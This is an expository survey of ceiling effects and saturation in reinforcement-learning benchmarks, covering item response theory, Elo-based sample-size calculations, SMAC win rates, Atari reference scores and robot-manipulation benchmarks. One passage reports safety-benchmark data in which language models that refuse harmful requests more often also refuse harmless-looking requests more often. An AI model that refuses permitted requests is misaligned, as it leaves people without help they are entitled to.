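# Ceiling effects and saturated benchmarks in reinforcement learning evaluation

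## What a ceiling effect is and why reinforcement learning is prone to it

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy for the people or programs taking it that their scores bunch near the maximum and no longer show which of them are better. The term comes from educational and psychological testing. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, have the same weakness, and it is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. For instance, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) warned in *SMACv2* that win rates on a popular set of battles from the video game StarCraft II were so close to perfect that better algorithms might no longer score higher.

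### Ceiling effects in human testing

Suppose a teacher gives thirty children ten easy words to spell, and twenty-five of them get all ten right. The teacher learns something about the other five but almost nothing about which of the twenty-five spells best. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) draw on dictionaries of statistics to describe two features of such cases. Scores bunch together, so the measure no longer responds to changes in the trait it is meant to track. The spread of the scores also shrinks, which causes problems for many of the usual statistical tests.

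A ceiling effect can distort results well before most people reach the top score. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* (2025), ninth-graders took a form of an ability test that its developers considered suitable for high-ability pupils of that age. Fewer than about 5% got a perfect score on any part, yet the correlations between ability and later achievement were still too low. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* (2026) follows a looser rule of thumb common in clinical research, that a ceiling effect is present if more than 15% of patients get the highest score.

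It can be hard to agree on whether a ceiling effect has spoiled a particular result. In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people who had just seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference between the groups. Schnall replied that too many of its participants had given the maximum rating for any difference to show. Several other researchers reanalysed the data, each by a different method, and most concluded that the ceiling could not explain the failure to replicate. According to Šimkovic and Träuble, the parties agreed on little except that the standard tests are problematic near a ceiling. Comparing two learning algorithms that both score 98% raises much the same problem, because a tie near the maximum is weak evidence that the two are equal.

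### Agents, policies and scores

OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes reinforcement learning in terms of an agent and an environment. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the world it acts in, usually a simulation. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the environment, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and gives the agent a reward, a number that measures how good the current situation is. For a simulated car, the observation might be a camera image, the action a steering angle, and the reward a point for each metre driven without a collision. An episode is one complete attempt, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent learns to act in ways that make the return as large as possible.

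An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, nowadays usually a neural network. A closed-loop policy depends on what the agent observes, so the car brakes because there is something in front of it. An open-loop policy follows a fixed schedule, such as turning left at second three and braking at second nine, regardless of what is on the road.

A scenario is one test situation with its starting conditions, such as a map, a game level or a stretch of terrain. A benchmark's scenarios together make up its suite. When a scenario has a clear goal, researchers usually report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal or wins. This measure has a ceiling of 100%, and a narrow win counts the same as a crushing one.

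Games with points allow a finer measure, but a point in one game is worth something quite different in another. Researchers therefore rescale:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the commonly used reference scores for Atari 2600 games. In Pong, random play averages −20.7 points and the human 14.6. A match ends when one side has 21 points, so a flawless agent gets (21 + 20.7) ÷ (14.6 + 20.7), or about 1.18, which is the maximum. In Breakout, the two reference scores are 1.7 and 30.5, so an agent that collects 300 points gets about 10.4. Agents can therefore exceed human level in both games, but the maximum normalized score is much higher in Breakout than in Pong. *The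 Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that the "human" is a single test player whom one research team employed for a 2015 paper.

### Ceiling, floor, saturation and headroom

A ceiling effect is the loss of information about agents when their scores bunch near the highest value a test can give. A floor effect is the same loss at the bottom, when nearly every agent fails. Both depend on the scoring as well as on the scenarios. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) showed this by scoring the same runs in several ways, including runs from 40 programming contests that AI models had entered. Contest points separated the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. Scoring only whether a model had matched the median human contestant produced a ceiling effect. Five models passed 39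 of the 40 contests and the top ten became indistinguishable, even though just under half of all runs had beaten that human. Raising the pass mark to the level of the contest winner separated the newest models again but produced a floor effect among the older ones, 89% of which scored zero on every contest.

A ceiling effect occurs when agents differ in ways a test was meant to measure, but the scale doesn't go high enough to show the difference. A perfect score alone doesn't prove that this has happened. An agent that never loses at noughts and crosses has nothing left to learn about winning or drawing against a perfect opponent, so its score accurately reflects its ability.

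A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best agents. A ceiling effect is the most familiar cause, but there are others. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well language-model agents fix real software faults, Dong and colleagues found that the top ten agents scored 76% to 80% in September 2026, with no significant difference between any two of them. Together the ten had solved 91% of the tasks, so each had still failed some solvable ones.

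Some researchers would not call a case like this saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it "stagnation". But the ceiling is seldom known, so they use the best score anyone has reached as a stand-in. By that standard, a group of agents tied at 40% is also at the ceiling if no one has scored higher. Akhtar and colleagues concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines saturation more broadly, as a reduced range for telling models apart, "often but not always near a scale ceiling". This definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require guessing where the ceiling is.

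Headroom is the distance between the best score so far and the best score attainable, which has to be guessed. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) uses headroom as a sign of how long a benchmark will stay useful. The best attainable score can be well short of 100%. If a program generates 100 mazes at random, five of them have no way out, and the best agent scores 94%, the headroom is one point, although it looks like six on the leaderboard.

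### Why reinforcement learning is exposed

In most of machine learning, researchers keep test examples separate from training examples. In reinforcement learning, however, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, described it as customary to train and test in the same environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still found this in research on Atari games and on the simulated robots of the physics engine MuJoCo. Testing this way can make sense, for example when a controller will only ever run one machine in one hall. But the score then measures how well the agent has learned those scenarios, and people tend to read it as a measure of the skill in general.

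Agents can score far higher on the levels they were trained on than on new ones. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a single level of a simple dungeon game modelled on Zelda. The agents averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8 on that level, but their averages on the game's four other human-designed levels ranged from −0.58 to 0.07. An agent acting at random did better on three of those four. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game with a practically unlimited supply of computer-generated levels, and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels. The gap was smaller but still noticeable with 16,000 training levels.

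The same experiments suggest that testing agents on their training levels also influenced which methods people used. Techniques that keep a network from memorising its examples are routine elsewhere in machine learning but were rare in reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues presume this is because the techniques bring no visible benefit when the training levels are also the test levels. Several of these techniques clearly helped on unseen CoinRun levels.

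Overlap can also occur in the design of the algorithm. Designers tune an algorithm's settings by hand, and if they do so on the same games used for the final score, they have fitted the method to the test, even if every agent is trained from scratch. Early Atari research set aside a few games for tuning, but Castro reports that this has become less common.

Many simulators are also nearly deterministic. If every episode begins in the same state and nothing afterwards is random, the same actions always lead to the same result, so an agent could win every time by replaying one winning sequence without observing anything. Ellis and colleagues state formally that, with a fixed start and fixed dynamics, there is always an optimal policy that uses only the time step and, in a team, the agent's identity. The Atari console is deterministic by design. Researchers have tried to fix this by starting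 each episode with a random number of idle moves, and by using sticky actions, where the console occasionally repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose.

Finally, results for a whole suite are usually reported as a single average. If a method has a success rate of 100% in nine scenarios and 20% in a tenth, its average is 92%. A new method that doubles the success rate in the hard scenario raises the average to only 94%, which looks like a small gain near the top of the scale. When scores have no cap, a few scenarios can instead dominate the average. When Dong and colleagues applied the formula behind the human-normalised score to their programming contests, 79% of the total came from the top 5% of tasks. Castro compared two well-known algorithms on different selections of Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the selection. Castro recommends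 relying less on the aggregate and analysing each game separately.

### Three things a high score can hide

A high score can hide differences between methods. Suppose two board game programs each beat a beginner in 100 games out of 100. One could hold its own against a master and the other would lose to any decent club player, but their scores against the beginner are identical. This is the ceiling effect in the strict sense, and testing against a stronger opponent removes it.

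A score at the ceiling can also hide failures in situations that the suite rarely or never contains. Suppose a driving agent is tested only on empty roads and finishes every route. The score is correct for those roads, but it does not show what the agent does when a child steps off the kerb, and adding more empty roads would not show this either. Longer, twistier roads might well lower the score and restore a ranking among several such agents, but they would still not test how the agents respond to pedestrians.

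An agent can also score highly because the scenarios never required the ability they were meant to test. Suppose a designer wants to test memory. A coloured light at the entrance of a maze shows whether the exit is on the left or the right, and the agent is meant to remember the colour until it reaches the junction. If the designer mistakenly puts the exit on the left every time, an agent with no memory can score 100% by always turning left.

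The hidden failure and the unneeded ability often both come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training scenarios but not in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents regularly rely on such cues, "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons", and fail on simplified versions of the training task that people handle easily. So an agent can fail in a scenario that isn't harder in any ordinary sense, and a benchmark suite that gets harder every year may still miss the failures that matter.

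When a benchmark doesn't require the ability it is meant to test, the problem can go unnoticed at scores far below perfect, unlike a ceiling effect. Suppose the exit is on the left in 70% of the mazes instead of all of them. The agent that always turns left now scores 70% without using memory, but its score looks like respectable partial progress on a benchmark with 30 points of headroom. Making the mazes harder doesn't necessarily fix this. With two junctions in a row, each with its own light and the same bias, the agent's score drops to 49%, but a reader who doesn't know what an agent without memory would score may still take that as evidence of memory.

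## What a score near the maximum can and cannot show

A score depends on both the agent and the scenario, and a ceiling effect is a mismatch in which the scenario is too easy for the agent. A formula used in chess and educational testing measures this mismatch. With it, we can calculate how many episodes it takes to tell two agents apart and explain why that number rises steeply once both agents nearly always succeed.

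### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Educational testers do the same with a pupil and a question, and call the method item response theory. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, carried the idea over to robots that handle objects. They gave 44 policies an ability and 212 test cases a difficulty, both on the Elo scale used in chess. In its simplest form, the formula for the probability p that a policy succeeds is:

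p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

A policy whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 400 points above the difficulty, its odds of success are 10 to 1, or 91%, and at 800 points above they are 100 to 1, or 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but the success rate has less room to rise. Yang and colleagues point out that doubling the odds takes about 120 points anywhere on the scale. That raises a 50% success rate to 67%, but a 90% rate only to 95%.

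Suppose two policies have abilities of 1900 and 2000. In a scenario of difficulty 2000, they succeed 36% and 50% of the time. In a scenario of difficulty 1200, they succeed 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. The difference in ability is the same in both scenarios, but the difference in success rate shrinks from 14 percentage points to less than one.

How many episodes would it take to notice? A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when the policies are equal (a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The number of episodes each policy then needs is roughly

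n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%.

| Difficulty of the scenario | Policy of ability 1900 | Policy of ability 2000 | Episodes needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 36.0% | 50.0% | about 190 |
| 1800 | 64.0% | 76.0% | about 230 |
| 1600 | 84.9% | 90.9% | about 460 |
| 1400 | 94.7% | 96.9% | about 1,200 |
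| 1200 | 98.3% | 99.0% | about 3,700 |

Near the middle of the range, changes in difficulty have little effect on the number of episodes needed. Making the scenario 200 points easier than 2000 adds only about 40 episodes per policy, whereas the last 200 points in the table add 2,500. The formula is symmetrical, so a scenario that is too hard is as uninformative as one that is too easy. In a scenario of difficulty 2700, the two policies succeed 1.0% and 1.7% of the time, and telling them apart again takes about 3,700 episodes each.

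With small samples, the two policies usually tie in the easiest scenario. If each plays 20 episodes, both finish without a failure 58% of the time.

### Why an easy episode carries so little information

As a scenario gets easier and the success rate approaches 100%, the results become less noisy, which should make comparisons easier. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% to about 0.01 at 99%. But the success rate also becomes less sensitive to ability, which makes comparisons harder. Under the logistic model, the slope of p with respect to ability is p(1 − p) multiplied by a constant.

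Statisticians measure the information in one result as the slope squared, divided by the variance. At a success rate of p, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p) and the variance equals p(1 − p), so the information in one episode is also proportional to p(1 − p). It is greatest at a success rate of 50%, and falls to about a third of that maximum at 90% and about a twenty-fifth at 99%.

This explains the numbers in the table. A policy of ability 1950, halfway between the two policies, would succeed 43% of the time at difficulty 2000 and 98.7% of the time at difficulty 1200. The values of p(1 − p) are 0.245 and 0.013, a ratio of about 19, which is also roughly the ratio of 3,700 to 190.

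It also follows that no scenario stays informative permanently. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates this with HellaSwag, a language-model test, and a simulated model whose ability rose steadily over training. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end. However, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which used the same formula to choose test questions for a language-model agent, notes that questions chosen for being informative aren't representative, so the pass rate on them need not match the pass rate on the whole benchmark. A set of scenarios with success rates near 50% is therefore useful for ranking agents but poor for estimating how often they succeed overall.

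The figures near the ceiling are optimistic because real tests don't fit the model exactly. When Yang and colleagues grouped their robot results by the predicted gap between policy and task, the observed scores differed from the predicted ones by 2.9 points on average. That is a good fit over the whole range, but the error is several times the 0.8-point difference between the two policies in the easy scenario. A simulator fault that ruined 1% of episodes under either policy would also lower the two success rates to 97.3% and 98.0% and raise the number of episodes needed from about 3,700 to about 6,400.

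Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds usually produces two policies of somewhat different ability. So testing two policies from different algorithms for 3,700 episodes each might show that one policy is better without showing which algorithm tends to produce better policies.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Surgeons faced a version of this problem when reports of new keyhole operations began to list no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

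An agent with failure rate f completes n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for f gives a 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. After 100 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering the bound to one failure in a thousand episodes requires 3,000 episodes without a failure.

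A perfect score sets a minimum on a policy's ability but no maximum. A success rate of at least 97% puts the policy at least 600 points above the scenario's difficulty, but the data would fit a lead of 1,000 or 5,000 points just as well, and the best-fitting ability is infinite. Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem with policies and tasks whose trials all scored zero, and they added weak prior assumptions about plausible values to keep every estimate finite. For an agent that never fails, those assumptions largely determine how far the estimate lies above the minimum.

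The n in the rule must count independent episodes. If the scenario and the policy are both deterministic, every episode is the same, so a thousand wins count as only one observation.

The bound also applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. For example, a delivery robot might fail on every icy pavement but be tested on routes where only one episode in a thousand has ice. It would have a 74% chance of completing 300 test episodes without meeting any. The 1% bound from 300 episodes without a failure would be correct for those routes, where the robot's true failure rate is 0.1%. But in a cold January, when one episode in five has ice, the same robot would fail 20% of the time.

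### How an average hides a failure

Even if the suite includes the hard scenario, the average can hide an agent's poor performance on it. Suppose agent A succeeds 100% of the time in nine scenarios and 40% in the tenth, while agent B succeeds 94% of the time in all ten. Both average 94%, so running more episodes will not separate their averages.

The two agents fail equally often as long as the ten scenarios come up equally often. If half of all episodes come from the tenth scenario, agent A's success rate drops to 70% while agent B's stays at 94%.

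Unlike the average, the results for each scenario show the difference almost immediately. With ten episodes per scenario, agent A would typically succeed in about four of the ten episodes in the tenth scenario. Agent B has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of doing that badly in any given scenario. So 100 episodes are enough to find the weakness if someone looks at the scenarios separately or uses a measure such as CVaR (conditional value at risk), which averages only the scenarios where an agent does worst.

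### An index of saturation

To measure how far a benchmark is saturated, Akhtar and colleagues built an "uncertainty-aware" index, which compares the spread of the best scores with the error in measuring them. Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The spread in units of measurement error is

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] ÷ √n}

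where n is the number of test items, and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when S is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "very high" when it is 0.9 or above.

The formula unusually has √n where an ordinary standard error would have n. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with plain n the largest ones would have had such small errors that they could hardly ever count as saturated. The square root is a compromise that strongly affects the index. For example, if the best model scores 94% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 92%, the index is 0.74, which is high saturation. Yet by an ordinary calculation those two models are more than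 five standard errors apart, which makes them clearly distinguishable.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the results. Replacing √n with n left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. Using the top three models instead of the top five also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48% stayed in the same category. Most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore better suited to ranking benchmarks by saturation than to declaring a particular one saturated.

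Saturation in this sense can occur far below 100%, since a high index only requires the leading scores to be close together. If the best model on the same 10,000 questions scores 42% and the fifth best scores 40%, the index is 0.92, higher than for 94% and 92%. Measurement error is largest near the middle of the scale, so a two-point gap there is smaller relative to the error. The gap between 40% and 42% also corresponds to a smaller difference in ability, about 14 Elo points, compared with 54 for the gap between 92% and 94%.

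Scores can bunch at 42% because the remaining tasks are faulty or impossible, or because all current models share a weakness. In the second case, the benchmark may start separating models again. Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example of a plateau that ended with a breakthrough in how models were built. When five models score 99%, the index is the same whether they have mastered the task or the test has only become too easy for them.

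In reinforcement learning, the index suits success rates, but a game score with no upper limit needs a different error estimate. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs, so a gap between two learning methods will look more certain than it is. Akhtar and colleagues developed the index on 60 text-only language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them highly or very highly saturated.

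### Item response theory and Atari games

The saturation index describes a whole benchmark, while item response theory can be applied to each scenario in it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020) did this with Atari games in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, well before the recent work on robots and language models. They collected published results for about 40 learning techniques on 49 games and counted a result as a success if it reached the human reference score.

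Their model has one more quantity than the Elo formula. Besides its difficulty, each game has a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information in one result becomes a²p(1 − p), as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) set out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. A game can therefore be uninformative because it is too easy or too hard, or because success in it has little to do with ability.

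The study left out eight of the 49 games because every technique had the same result when human level was the pass mark. The preliminary version, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), names them. Krull showed a ceiling effect, with every technique at or above human level. The other seven, including Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, showed a floor effect because no technique reached that level. Both effects depend on the choice of pass mark.

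Boxing is useful for evaluating weak techniques but not strong ones. Its difficulty is −2.65, on a scale where the techniques' abilities run from about −3 to 3, and its discrimination is 1.45. A technique of ability 2 would pass 99.9% of the time, so one result provides about 200 times less information about it than about a technique whose ability equals Boxing's difficulty. Robotank has a discrimination of only 0.19, so a result on it provides little information about any technique.

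Discrimination was negative in four of the remaining 41 games, including Tennis, which means that better techniques were less likely to succeed in them. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that this may be because winning points in Tennis takes fairly elaborate play, but an agent can avoid a heavy defeat by never serving. A success in Tennis raises an agent's average over all the games, like any other success, but slightly lowers the fitted model's estimate of its ability.

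Forty agents is a small sample for estimates like these. Three games have discriminations of about 50 or more, with Asterix the highest at 58. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that such values can arise when a test item happens to split the agents perfectly into those above and those below some level, because the best-fitting curve is then a vertical step and the estimate of discrimination grows without limit. A value of 58 probably means that the game split these 40 techniques cleanly. The estimates also depend on which agents are in the sample, so adding stronger techniques can change a game's estimated difficulty even though the game is unchanged.

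### Where a single ability number fails

All these calculations assume that a single number can describe each agent's ability. If that is true and no scenario has negative discrimination, then in every scenario the more able of two agents is at least as likely to succeed as the other. No pair of ability numbers can fit agents A and B above, because A is better in nine scenarios and B is better in the tenth.

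Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, across 134 language models and eight safety benchmarks, a single ability accounted for 47% of the variation between models, and three together accounted for 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Safety benchmarks may be an extreme case, since caution raises scores on one test and lowers them on another, but a similar trade-off can occur in a game suite where some levels reward patience and others reward speed. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that methods with a single ability scale can miss behaviour specific to one skill.

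Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo added a second measure, generality, to capture part of what the single number leaves out. A general agent does about equally well in all games of similar difficulty, so it passes nearly every game up to some difficulty and few beyond it. An agent that masters some hard games but fails some easy ones has low generality. Across the Atari techniques, generality and ability were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.16), so a technique with high ability could still fail some easy games.

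Yang and colleagues instead gave each policy a separate correction for each benchmark, which the simple formula above leaves out. The corrections can be large. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of trials on the LIBERO benchmark, but its level there is 657 points above its level on RoboDojo, a newer and harder benchmark. A drop of 657 points would turn a 90% success rate into 17% under the formula, even if the task were no harder.

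A more basic problem is that a difficulty rating describes a scenario only as it was during the tests. The formula cannot predict how the difficulty will change when someone moves the camera or rearranges the objects. Yang and colleagues treat a task with randomised surroundings as a new test case, whose difficulty has to be estimated from new trials. On the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 they also had to give each policy a separate correction for the randomised tasks, because a change of conditions can affect some policies much more than others. A policy with a 99% success rate and an 800-point lead in the original scenario may lose 50 points of that lead or all 800 when the surroundings change, and the original success rate does not show which will happen.

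## How quickly benchmarks have saturated: surveys of published results

Surveys of published scores can show how long benchmarks stay useful. Three large surveys cover StarCraft battles for teams of agents, robots that handle objects, and tests of language models. In all three fields, many benchmarks saturated within about two years of release, although each survey used its own criterion for saturation.

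### StarCraft battles

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn to work as a team. The most popular benchmark is SMAC, which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. In each scenario, or map, a team of learning units fights units controlled by the game's built-in AI. The usual score is the win rate.

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) recorded by hand the algorithms, maps, training lengths and scores reported in 75 papers accepted between 2016 and April 2022. Of these papers, 37 used SMAC, 13 of them exclusively. For 14 of the most popular SMAC maps, they also found the best win rate any algorithm had reached each year. By 2021, two years after SMAC appeared, the best win rates were at or near 100% on most of these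 maps and around 80% to 90% on the few others.

A yearly maximum is a generous measure, since a single paper with a near-perfect result can raise it. The data are also coarse, because when a paper showed its results only in a graph, the team read the values to within 5%. That is precise enough to show the rise, but not to compare two algorithms at 96% and 99%.

The surveyed papers typically used only a few maps each. They used 39 different maps in total, half of which appeared in only one or two papers. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports that six earlier works used four to eleven maps each.

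The choice of maps can determine which algorithm looks best. Gorsane and colleagues showed this with the original SMAC data, which cover 14 maps with five training runs per algorithm. They compared VDN and QMIX, which both train a team of agents through a shared estimate of how well the team is doing. VDN adds up the agents' individual estimates, while QMIX combines them with a neural network. QMIX was clearly better on the full set of maps, but on a subset of six, a typical number for the field, the difference disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster.

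Ceiling and floor effects probably explain much of this. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports later runs in which QMIX won at least 96% of the time on three of those six maps and never won on two others. On the sixth, Samvelyan and colleagues had already found that QMIX and VDN performed best and that both had levelled off.

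Gorsane and colleagues grouped the published win rates by training length, which was most often 2 million time steps. With less training than that, win rates varied widely even on the easiest maps. With 2 million steps or more, they converged on higher values, including on maps labelled "hard" and "super hard". The papers also differed in their algorithms and settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that some maps had seemed difficult partly because researchers stopped training early.

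Simple algorithms also did better than expected on a benchmark that is supposed to require teamwork. Gorsane and colleagues found that several supposedly difficult maps, most clearly one called corridor, were easy for independent learners. An independent learner learns only from its own experience, without the central component that methods such as QMIX use during training.

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) had already reported such results for independent PPO, which applies a standard single-agent algorithm to each unit separately. After 10 million steps, it won 80% of battles on corridor and 60% and 90% on two other "super hard" maps. The paper cites a 0% win rate on corridor for a centrally trained version of the same algorithm. But another independent algorithm that did well on corridor did badly on the map MMM2, according to Gorsane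 and colleagues.

### Difficulty labels that went out of date

Samvelyan and colleagues sorted SMAC's maps into "easy", "hard" and "super hard" based on how the algorithms of 2019 performed in their own experiments. QMIX won more than 95% of the time on all five easy maps, which they kept as a check that new code works. Every algorithm did poorly on the five super hard maps, though QMIX alone made real progress on two of them.

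Two years later, Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX's settings separately for each map. The table shows the best median win rates on the five super hard maps.

| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% |

Tuned QMIX won 100% of games on 12 of the study's 15 maps and at least 90% on the other three. These scores are inflated because the team tuned it on the same maps used for the final score, but they still show that an algorithm from 2018 could win on maps that had looked nearly impossible. The untuned version's results did not follow the maps' difficulty labels. It won 98% of games on MMM2, which is labeled "super hard", but only 84% on two of the "hard" maps.

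Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022. They say every map outside the super hard category has become trivial, and found that researchers were using fewer of the easy ones. But papers were also dropping independent learners from their comparisons, which makes it harder to notice when a map requires less teamwork than its label suggests.

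*QSIM* (2026) still uses the old difficulty labels. It tests a new method on eight SMAC maps, which it describes as two easy, four hard and two super hard. Two of the four hard maps are on Hu and colleagues' list of easy ones. Tuned QMIX had reached 100% on seven of the eight maps by 2021, so a reader who relies on the labels would expect far more headroom than there is. *QSIM* also tests the method on SMACv2, a newer version with randomised starting positions and unit types.

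### How long robot benchmarks last

Yang and colleagues measured, in months, how long benchmarks for robots that handle objects last. They built an Elo scale of policies and tasks from 395,092 trials in four simulated benchmarks. About 74% of the trials came from public leaderboards, 3% from one published paper and the rest from the team's own runs. The team chose 44 policies, dating from December 2022 to October 2026, to include the best on each benchmark and others that had influenced the field. Twenty-five of the policies had results on at least two benchmarks, which let the team put all 212 test cases on one scale.

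Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. The expected score is close to the success rate, but some benchmarks give partial credit for failed attempts. The table shows how long each benchmark lasted by this criterion. SimplerEnv has separate results for two robots, and RoboTwin 2.0 for clean and randomised scenes.

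| Benchmark | Release | Months until saturation | Tasks on which the best policy expects at least 50%, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | at most 12 | 100% |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot | May 2024 | 7 | 100% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | May 2024 | 21 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | June 2025 | 0 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | June 2025 | 16 | 96% |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | not yet saturated | 44% |

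Benchmarks that were hard at release took 7 to 21 months to saturate. These figures are approximate because a policy outside the sample may have reached the threshold earlier. LIBERO's 12 months is an upper limit because the first policy in the sample to be tested on it came out a year after the benchmark.

The figure for RoboTwin's clean scenes is zero because Yang and colleagues date each result by the release of the policy or the benchmark, whichever is later. The policy π0.5 came out two months before RoboTwin 2.0, so its result is dated to the benchmark's release. But developers usually train a policy further on a benchmark's own data before testing it, so the actual test presumably took place later.

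The 50% criterion detects saturation early. A benchmark that has just met it can still separate good policies, because episodes are most informative at a success rate of 50%. In the randomised RoboTwin scenes, the middle 80% of tasks span about 420 Elo points. A policy rated at the top of that range succeeds 50% of the time on the hardest of these tasks and 92% of the time on the easiest, so a better policy could still score higher. The best average score on these scenes was 76% in October 2026, even though they count as saturated. If the criterion required an expected score of 90% instead of 50%, only LIBERO would count as saturated, and it took 21 months to reach that level.

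LIBERO has a real ceiling effect, so ranking policies on it takes more trials. Yang and colleagues tested how many trials each benchmark needs to rank policies in nearly their final order (a rank correlation of 0.95). RoboDojo and RoboTwin 2.0 needed only 1% of their trials, fewer than 100 per policy on average. LIBERO needed half of its trials, about 950 per policy, because most of them were successes that barely separated the policies.

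Progress was also uneven. On the randomised RoboTwin scenes, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. Someone looking at the scores in July might have concluded that the benchmark had reached its limit.

Performance on RoboDojo is also improving quickly. In the benchmark's first four months, the share of tasks on which the best policy was expected to succeed at least half the time rose from 11% to 44%. Yang and colleagues forecast saturation around September 2027, but this assumes a pace of improvement estimated from eight record-setting policies in four months. At the slower pace seen on the randomised RoboTwin scenes, RoboDojo would saturate in 2029.

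Language models with no robot training are also part of this rise. The RoboDojo team connected three of them to the simulated robot through the same fixed program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, ranked 39th among the 44 policies, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, ranked sixth. The three models scored 12 points above the scale's predictions on open-ended tasks, but 7 points below them on precision tasks and 9 points below on long ones. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65% on RoboDojo, against 42% for the best policy in the survey. Yang and colleagues could not include it in their estimates because no results for individual tasks were available.

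### Predicting scores on another benchmark

If benchmarks measure a general skill, a policy's results on some of them should predict its results on another. Yang and colleagues tested this by hiding all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicting them from its results on the others. Over 61 such cases, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for guessing the average of the other policies on the same tasks.

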